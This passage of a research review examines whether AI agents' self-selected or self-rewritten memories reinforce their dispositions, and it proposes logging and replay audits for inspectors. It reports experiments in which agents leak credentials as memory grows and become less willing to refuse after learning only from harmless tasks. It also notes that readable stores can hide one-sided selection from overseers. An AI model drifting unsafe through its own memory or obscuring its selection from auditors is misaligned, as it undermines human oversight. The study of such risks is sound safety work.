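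For the older model, Liu divided the total distance into a part due to content and a part due to retrieval. To measure the effect of content, Liu drew entries at random from the biased store. To measure the effect of retrieval, Liu had a model rewrite the biased entries to remove the bias, then ran the usual similarity search on the rewritten store. Liu concludes in the list of contributions that "content contamination dominates", but describes the two parts in the results as comparable, with content only slightly larger.

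The results can't show which description is right. The second measurement changes only the text of the entries and keeps the same search rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Any remaining difference from the clean store could come from traces of bias that the rewriting missed, or from other changes to the wording. The paper also gives a distance of 0.70 for what appears to be the same comparison, but the retrieval part would have to be about 3 to fit the reported total of 6.82.

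A log of the retrieved entries is more informative. When biased entries made up 20% of the store, they made up 23% of what the search returned. At 40% of the store they made up 50% of the results, and at 80% they made up 80%. The search returned biased entries roughly in proportion to their share of the store, with at most a moderate preference for them. The second agent did not write its own queries or rate the entries, so the study does not test the first condition. It gives weak support to the second condition for one bias in one model. It provides no evidence on the third, because the memories passed between agents only once.

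To measure the effect of retrieval, an experimenter would need to search one fixed, mixed store of memories with queries from two agents, only one of which favours long answers. A third agent with no known preference could then answer using each set of results, and comparing its answers would show how much the difference in retrieval affects them.

### Importance scores against plain similarity

If a model's importance ratings reinforced its dispositions, a memory that uses them might do worse over time than one that ranks by similarity alone. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, compared eight memory designs, including one of each kind. Their agents handled office email for an invented medical practice and an invented university registrar, and in mailboxes from the energy company Enron. They measured harm as unsafe use of old information, such as including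 one patient's details in a reply about another.

Such errors may increase over time because the incoming emails become more sensitive, so counting them as time passes would be misleading. On Enron's emails, even an agent without memory committed more violations as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore took a snapshot of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each snapshot on the same 40 emails, without storing the replies. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent committed it with memory but not without, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved entry.

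On the two invented streams, the rate of such violations rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for four designs, including the *Generative Agents* design, which uses importance scores, and long-term memory, which ranks by similarity alone. The rate mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a short-term memory that returned only the latest items. The researchers had chosen test emails that caused trouble in a pilot run, so these are not rates for ordinary use. A random set of emails gave lower rates with the same upward trend.

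The design with importance scores therefore did not do consistently worse than the one using similarity alone. The medical practice is the only setting where Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe it as the fastest to deteriorate. The 13 patients there had overlapping stories, which made it easy to retrieve the wrong person's details.

Even that difference cannot be attributed to the importance scores alone, because the *Generative Agents* memory also favours recent entries and writes reflections, and the similarity-only memory does neither. The researchers attribute the poor result in the medical practice to broad retrieval combined with heavy summarising. But this design scored only 0.15 for summarising in their retrieval logs, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it mostly returned original entries. Another design that summarises scored 0.8. A fair test of the importance scores would run the *Generative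 Agents* memory twice, once with the model's ratings and once with the same ratings shuffled among the entries.

The judge that counted violations was also too strict. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such mistakes raise all the rates equally and so can't create a trend. This is plausible for most of the mistakes, but perhaps not all. The judge sometimes counted a violation when the agent gave people their own information, and a larger store contains more of that information to retrieve. The mistakes may also be more common with some memory designs than others.

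The upward trend remained in several designs after the stored interactions were shuffled, which suggests that the amount and kind of content mattered more than the order. This explanation does not require the agent to favour anything. The experiment also provides little evidence about the third condition. The emails came in a fixed stream and no test reply entered the store, so one violation could not make the next more likely.

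A second set of tests shows that memory growth can affect an agent's behaviour even when the relevant memory stays the same. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work with a user's files and keep their memory as plain text. In each of 20 tasks, the memory held a workflow note, written by the agent, that could lead it to expose a password or other credential. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer notes from unrelated work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed credentials more often as this text grew, although GPT-5.4 reached a rate of only 0.10 (two tasks in 20) on OpenClaw, compared with 0.30 on SecLaw.

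The researchers suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions, and that its frequent mentions of configurations and services make credentials seem routine. They did not test filler on an unrelated subject, which would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, an old habit gained influence although no selector had favoured it. Experiments comparing an agent's own selection with an independent selector's should therefore give both copies of the agent the same amount of text on similar subjects.

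### Damage from rewriting

A memory can also get worse without selection. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested agents that repeatedly turn past attempts into general lessons. In its rewriting experiments, the whole memory was in the context at every test, so no ranking or query could affect which lessons the model read.

The best-known result uses ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms coloured grids. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its stored lessons after each. The abstract and the lead author's web summary both say the model later failed on 54% of these puzzles. In the detailed results, however, its accuracy fell to about 54%, so it failed on about 46%. After ten rounds it solved ten of the 19 (52.6%). When the model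 wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model happened to solve. A fairer repeat used 33 puzzles and ten runs per condition. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after the first pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after the tenth. The 20-point drop from the no-memory rate is still large, especially since the lessons came from correct solutions to the same puzzles.

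The researchers then changed what the model could do when it updated its memory, and tested the results on the same type of puzzle. The first and last figures in this table appeared earlier, in the discussion of self-graded memories. The steps between them help to explain the loss.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the old ones while writing | 50.0% |
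| Adds and deletes lessons, but does not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and does not see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records | 76.6% |

Much of the damage seems to come from the influence of old lessons on new ones, although the researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step. Preventing edits recovered 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first row and the last, and hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. This influence is a feedback loop that operates while the model writes, so an independent selector at the retrieval stage would not break it.

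In the web summary of *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, lead author Dylan Zhang suggests that memories become faulty because each update is newly generated text, and the model is most likely to lose the unusual details. In Zhang's explanation, many updates make the memory drift towards what the model expects a good lesson to look like. One lesson began as an instruction to find the largest object. Fifty rounds later it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the solver could no longer tell from it what to measure.

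If this is right, rewriting could closely resemble reinforcement by self-selection. A model that tends to favour one-night data moves might gradually drop the warnings from its notes about them, because warnings are the details it least expects. Its notes would then increasingly support the disposition, even if they were retrieved at random. This remains a possibility, since the study measured accuracy and not preferences, but it gives experimenters a reason to keep the original records in both copies of an agent, or at least to have the same independent model rewrite both sets of notes.

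Memory length does not explain the decline in accuracy, since padding the context to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by fewer than 4 points. Individual lessons can also have clear effects. In an online shopping test, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought the product, and deleting it raised the agent's success rate. Such deletions are direct evidence for the second condition because they leave the model, the task and the rest of the memory unchanged.

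In another experiment, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their memory. The next table gives their accuracy on the same type of puzzle.

| Model | Without memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The researchers conclude that better models do not avoid the decline. But they measured it from the highest point of each curve, which they picked afterwards, so some decline is likely by chance alone. Claude Sonnet 5 also still did better at the end than it did without memory. The comparison with no memory is more reliable, and two of the four models ended about 10 points below their no-memory scores. However, the experiment had no second copy of the memory managed independently, so it can't show whether the agents' own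 choices caused the loss.

Agents that could either keep original records or write lessons mostly kept the records, and they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to write lessons. An agent that could only keep or delete original records did about as well. So an agent can help choose what it remembers and still benefit. The researchers did not compare the agent's choices with keeping the same number of records at random, so it is unclear whether those choices contributed to the benefit.

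### Tests of a changing tendency

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, is the study that comes closest to measuring a disposition. It examines agents that learn from their own experience, both on the web and in simulated physical environments. Experience from harmless tasks alone could make the agents less safe in high-risk situations. The researchers attribute this to the agents' records of carrying out tasks, which they say reinforce the tendency to act when the agent should refuse. When the agents also met harmful tasks, records of refusals reduced the decline in safety.

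This is evidence for the second condition, and the tendency involved matters for safety. The store is also lopsided, so its contents can explain the change without any biased selection. An agent that has met only harmless requests has had little reason to refuse, so even memories drawn at random would almost all be of completed tasks.

None of these experiments varies only the selector while tracking an agent's goals or values over many rounds. Xiong and colleagues come closest to isolating the selector, with their comparison of approval rules, while Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring goals or values. An experiment could do both, starting with a memory store that holds equal numbers of refusals and completed tasks. One copy of the agent would choose which records to retrieve, and a second would receive the same number from a selector that cannot distinguish the two kinds. Both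 would keep storing original records of what they did. At intervals, the experimenter would save each store and test the agent with it on a fixed set of requests, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their emails.

Such an experiment would need about 320 independent test tasks for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 59% and 48% in the theoretical example of skipped review, at the usual 5% level. The 40 test emails in the study of memory designs would be far too few. The experiment would also need many complete runs, because similar starting stores can end up in opposite states, as they did for Chen and colleagues. With one run per selector, an experimenter could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of self-selection.

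## Deployed systems: who selects the memories and what the records show

Comparing two selectors requires control over how an agent chooses its memories, which users of commercial products usually don't have. But these products have real users and, in some cases, years of stored conversations. The evidence they provide depends on who selects the memories and how much of the selection the product records.

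### ChatGPT

When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories and usually added to it only after a strong cue, such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, first released in April 2025, that also draws on past chats and writes memories from them without the user asking. OpenAI began releasing a more capable version in June 2026.

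OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT also selects the information relevant to a response, and looks for it only when this is likely to improve the answer. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected email. OpenAI says some users have automatic prioritisation of saved memories, but does not explain how it works or whether it uses a score.

Memories can also influence searches outside the memory store. ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, such as by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants. This helps when the detail is a real constraint, but if it is a mistaken conclusion, it could affect which evidence ChatGPT finds, including evidence that might have corrected it.

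Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct or delete items, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat without personalisation. A personalised answer may come with a list of sources, which users can sometimes mark as relevant or not relevant. These marks are feedback from outside the agent, but users can give them only on the sources they see. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) explains that the list is incomplete and may show some of the most relevant past chats rather than all those that ChatGPT searched and used.

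OpenAI tested whether the new memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. A one-sided selector could do well on all three tests. It could retrieve the company's billing software, the user's preference for short plans and the fact that the payroll move is next week, but, on how to do the move, return only memories that support doing it in one night.

### Claude and two coding agents

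Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, on its own or when the user asks. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that users can read, edit and delete every topic. They can also pause memory, erase it, or turn it off for a single chat before sending the first message. Anthropic mentions no importance score and does not explain how Claude chooses which topics to use when it answers.

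Searches of past chats are easier to follow, because each one appears in the conversation as a tool call and the answer links to the chats it used. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison praised an earlier version of this design because users could see when and how Claude consulted earlier conversations. He contrasted it with ChatGPT's memory, which he had criticised.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its memory in text files. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes its own notes in a separate folder. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an index file in this folder with one line for each memory. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. The agent opens the detailed notes only when it decides it needs them.

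The order of the lines in the index, rather than a score, decides what the agent sees at the start. If the index grows too long, the program prompts the agent to shorten it, and the agent chooses which lines to merge or drop. A memory listed on line 201 still exists as a file, but nothing in the context refers to it when the next session starts. The agent could then have the memory blindness that Du describes, even though the user can open the folder and read the note.

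OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does use a kind of score. OpenAI's *Memories* says that the feature is off by default and lets the agent remember things like preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex ranks these records when a background agent consolidates them into memory files. Codex puts the records the agent has cited most first, and breaks ties by when a record was last used, then by when its source was last updated.

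Codex ranks records by how often the agent has cited them and uses recency only to break ties. A record about a smooth one-night move, cited six times but last cited a month ago, would therefore rank above a record about lost invoices, cited five times and most recently today. In *Generative Agents*, retrieving the invoice record would restore its recency and could move it ahead. Codex removes records that have gone unused for too long, but until then a record that gained more citations early on can keep ranking higher.

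The agent can cite only the records it is given, so the citation count favours any record that starts with an advantage. This would reinforce a disposition only if the agent also cited records that agree with that disposition more often than equally useful ones that don't. An experimenter could test the effect of the counts by shuffling them among the records before each consolidation.

| System | Who writes the entries | What decides which return | Score | What the user can see and change |
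|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The user by request, ChatGPT during chats, and a background process | ChatGPT's judgement of relevance | None described | A summary, saved memories and some sources; can correct, delete or switch off |
| Claude | Claude, by itself or on request | Claude's searches of past chats; the choice among saved topics is unexplained | None described | Every topic and each search of past chats; can edit, delete, pause or switch off |
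| Claude Code | The agent writes notes, and the user writes instructions | Position in the index, then the agent's choice of files | None described | Every file; can edit, delete or switch off |
| Codex | Background agents | Rank during consolidation into memory files | Number of citations | Can switch the feature on |

### Why a readable store can hide the selection

Suppose an inspector opens the memory of the agent that planned the payroll move and finds the four entries about the billing move. All four are true and two describe problems, but the agent has proposed moving everything in one night.

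The store alone doesn't show why this happened. The agent may have searched for what worked and received only the favourable entry and the date of the move. It may have run a neutral search, received the entry about the lost invoices and judged the risk acceptable. Or it may never have searched. Checking the entries against outside evidence wouldn't show which of these happened, because no entry is false.

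A summary of the store is even harder to interpret, because someone or something has selected what it includes. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. An inspector who finds no mention of lost invoices there can't conclude that ChatGPT no longer has a record of them.

With Claude's visible searches, an inspector could at least read the query and see which chats the answer cites. But they couldn't tell whether the entry about lost invoices ranked third in a search that returned two results, or last out of hundreds. A narrow miss might depend on one word in the query, whereas a very low rank would suggest the search had little chance of finding the entry.

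Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files. The transcripts should show which notes the agent opened, so once they are deleted, an auditor may have all the notes but no record of which ones the agent used. In Anthropic's business plans, the audit log does not record members' edits to their memories, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the memory store contained on an earlier date.

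### What a useful record would contain

A record of the payroll task could look like this, using the similarity scores from the earlier example.

| What to record | Payroll example | What it would help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Context before the search | Includes the note "One-night moves suit this client" | What might have influenced the query |
| Query | "What worked in the billing move?" | Whether the agent asked about only one side |
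| Candidates and their scores | A 0.96, C 0.80, D 0.73, B 0.48 | Which entries narrowly missed |
| Entries shown | A and C | What the model could read |
| Action | Proposes a one-night payroll move | What followed the retrieval |

If the system also scored recency and importance, the record would need to list each component's score separately. A total score can show that memory A ranked first, but not whether a generous importance rating or a recent retrieval put it there. The record should also identify the versions of the agent's model and the embedding model, since an update to either could change the result of the same search.

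The program should create a record for every task, including those in which the agent did not search its memories. An auditor could then run a neutral query on the store as it stood at the time and see what the agent would have found. Redwood's proposal to count how often an agent refers to each memory would require much less, but a count would not show which other memories the agent could have found.

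Such records could compromise privacy, because the query, the candidates and the action may all contain personal information. Copying an entry into a log could also preserve text that the user later deletes. Recording only the entry's identifier would avoid the copy, but an auditor couldn't repeat the search after the entry was deleted. A compromise would be to keep full records for a short time. OpenAI already says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

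### Replaying a task with another selector

With a saved store, an auditor can test whether the agent's selection influenced what it did. The procedure for the payroll task would be:

1. Restore the store, the user's request and any files or tools to their state just before the task.
2. Run the agent many times with its own selection, because its output varies from run to run.
3. Run the same agent again, but let a fixed formula or a different model choose the entries. Keep the number of entries and their total length the same.
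4. Have someone who does not know which selector was used classify each plan as a one-night move or a gradual one.

Suppose the agent proposes a one-night move in 60 of 100 runs when it selects the memory entries itself, and in 40 of 100 when a formula ranks them by similarity to the user's request. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34 points. This would be good evidence that the choice of entries changed the agent's plans for this task.

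If the plans differed, the auditor would still have to vary the disposition to find out whether it caused the agent's choice of entries, since the agent might have written its query badly for some other reason. The difference also would not show that the formula selected better entries, because a one-night move may be the right plan. If the plans did not differ, the auditor would know only that the choice between these two sets of entries made little difference to this task. The agent might have made the same plan with any memories, or both selectors might have favoured the same side.

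A single replay can't test the third condition, which concerns repetition. The saved store reflects all the earlier selections, so both versions of the agent start with any bias in it. An auditor could start from a much earlier copy of the store and replay several months of tasks, but in a conversation the user's later messages respond to what the original agent said. Once the new agent says something different, those messages may no longer make sense. Self-contained coding tasks work better because the auditor can present them in the same order whatever the agent did before.

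The 200 runs in the example would take about 33 hours of computing time at ten minutes each, and would cover only one request. The auditor could shorten the runs by stopping each one at the first plan or tool call. Restoring the tools may take more work than running the model, especially if the original task involved live websites or other people.

Zhang and colleagues found that the way search results were presented affected how models used them. A replay should therefore insert the replacement entries in the same place and format as the originals, or the auditor might mistake an effect of format for an effect of selection.

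Claude Code users could try a limited version of this by copying the memory folder and using a fixed rule to choose which notes the agent reads. ChatGPT users can compare normal chats with unpersonalised temporary ones, and Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat. Those comparisons measure the effect of having memory at all, and can't isolate the effect of how memories are selected. In ChatGPT, the comparison also includes the effect of custom instructions.

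Several published experiments contain parts of a replay check. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested saved stores on a fixed set of emails, but each memory design had built its own store. Xiong and colleagues changed the text but not the selector in their test with corrected records. Chen and colleagues changed the retrieval rule, but neither rule let an agent select memories according to its own disposition.

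### Personas that return

Some users report that a ChatGPT persona persisted with memory on, as in the "Nova" accounts that Herd mentions. They usually can't see why it returned. ChatGPT may have retrieved a past chat in which the persona appeared, but greeting the persona by name or setting custom instructions can also bring it back. The model might also tend to adopt a similar persona with anyone who talks to it in a certain way, with or without memory.

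The reports are also a selected sample. People are probably more likely to post about a persona that survives for weeks than about one that vanishes the next day, so the number of reports can't show how often personas persist.

A user could test the role of memory by asking the same neutral question several times in ordinary chats and in temporary chats without personalisation. If the persona appeared only in the ordinary chats, memory or custom instructions probably carried it over. Repeating the test without the custom instructions would help to show which. Even then, the persona might have persisted because the user asked ChatGPT to remember it, and the result would then be little evidence of what the agent selects on its own.

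### A small firm's count of self-written text

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) provides better records from a much smaller setting, a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents in specialist roles. Each agent reads a file about its current work at the start of a session and updates it at the end. When the firm measured these files, nine agents were loading between 9 and 122 KB per session. Three others, whose files the firm had replaced with short stubs, were loading 2 to 3 KB. The largest file was nearly five times the limit for Claude Code's index.

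The firm's first scan missed this file because it was in an unusual folder. Emptying the files did not always reduce what the agents loaded. One agent's file shrank to 2 KB, but a status file that it also read at every start had grown to 66 KB and referred to 144 past sessions. Limiting one part of memory may therefore achieve little if the agent can write at length in another part that is always in its context.

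The files load whole, so there is no ranking or query to examine. The agent affects what it later loads through what it writes and leaves in the file. This makes the selection unusually easy to reconstruct, since the firm keeps old versions of its files and can see what an agent loaded in a given session. But it also means the count provides no evidence about biased searches or importance scores.

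The firm says that file size measures exposure, not harm. Its evidence of harm is mainly two cases. One agent's file had contained an outdated summary, and the agent confidently repeated this wrong answer three times in the session when the firm emptied the file. Another agent's status file had turned into a log of its past mistakes, and its supervisor found the agent hesitant and defensive. The firm suspects a loop in which reading old corrections makes the agent more tentative, which leads to more corrections and more log entries.

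This closely resembles a disposition that strengthens itself, but the firm had no comparison that could confirm it. The agent might have had harder tasks than the others, or a supervisor who expected hesitation might have noticed it more often. Comparing the nine agents that loaded large files with the three that didn't would not settle this, because the three worked mostly on research and coordination while the nine had other specialist jobs. A fairer test would give the hesitant agent the same tasks twice, once with its log of mistakes and once with an equally long log of routine work, and have someone rate its answers without knowing which log it had read.

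The firm also suggests that notes written at the end of a session are worse because the agent's context is nearly full by then. But it acknowledges that the agent also knows most about what happened at that point, so its notes might be more complete even if its judgement is poorer. The firm now has agents prune their files at the start of the next session, when the context is still mostly empty.

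The firm found that emptying a file could erase lasting lessons if nobody moved them elsewhere first. It created a temporary place for such lessons, but fourteen accumulated there for one agent, and the firm had to add a reminder at the start of each session.

### The SSGM proposal

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should not have direct control over its memory store. Its framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), puts a layer of checks between the agent and the store. When the agent tries to write an entry, the layer rejects any entry that contradicts a set of protected facts. When the agent searches, the layer removes results that the user has no permission to see, that lack a trusted origin or that are too old.

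These checks would stop some false or planted entries, but they don't address an agent selecting true entries one-sidedly. The agent could still ask only what had worked in the billing move, and entry A would pass every check. It could also store the conclusion that one-night moves are the best method, unless a protected fact contradicted it.

The age check might even make a biased selection last longer. Lam and colleagues use a decay function that another research group proposed:

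$$w(\Delta\tau) = e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{k}}$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the last successful retrieval, $\eta$ sets how quickly an entry ages, and $k$ sets the shape of the decline. Suppose, for illustration, that $\eta$ is 30 days, $k$ is 2, and the layer removes entries whose value falls below 0.5. An entry then expires after 25 days without retrieval. If the agent retrieves the note about short disruption every three weeks, that note never expires. If the agent doesn't ask about problems for a month, the note about lost invoices drops out of the active store, and a later question about what went wrong can't retrieve it from there. Under the rule in *Generative Agents*, an old entry loses points but can still be retrieved if it is relevant enough.

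SSGM also keeps a permanent log of raw observations, which it would use periodically to correct the active store. Lam and colleagues measure drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the store's embedding and that of an ideal, accurate record. They argue that if each update adds at most $\epsilon$ of drift, $T$ updates can add as much as $T\epsilon$, whereas a correction after every $N$ updates limits the growth to about $N\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, a correction every 50 updates would keep drift to about 0.5, plus any error the correction leaves.

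This result depends on each correction restoring the store to nearly its proper state. If the agent's own model made the corrections, it might interpret the raw observations according to the same disposition that distorted the store. The measure could also miss a small but important change, because a store that lost one warning about missing invoices might have almost the same embedding as before.

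SSGM is a conceptual design that Lam and colleagues did not test in the paper. They propose three hypotheses for later experiments: that the checks limit drift, that access rules reduce leaks between users, and that strict checks slow down writing. They also warn that a system that rejects contradictions too readily may fail to accept real changes, such as a user's new address. None of the hypotheses concerns whether an agent selects memories that favour its dispositions.

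The permanent log would help an auditor reconstruct what the agent had observed, but it would not show why the agent retrieved one memory and not another. Developers would have to log the queries, candidates and scores as well. They would also have to decide how to handle a user's request to delete a memory when nobody can alter the log.
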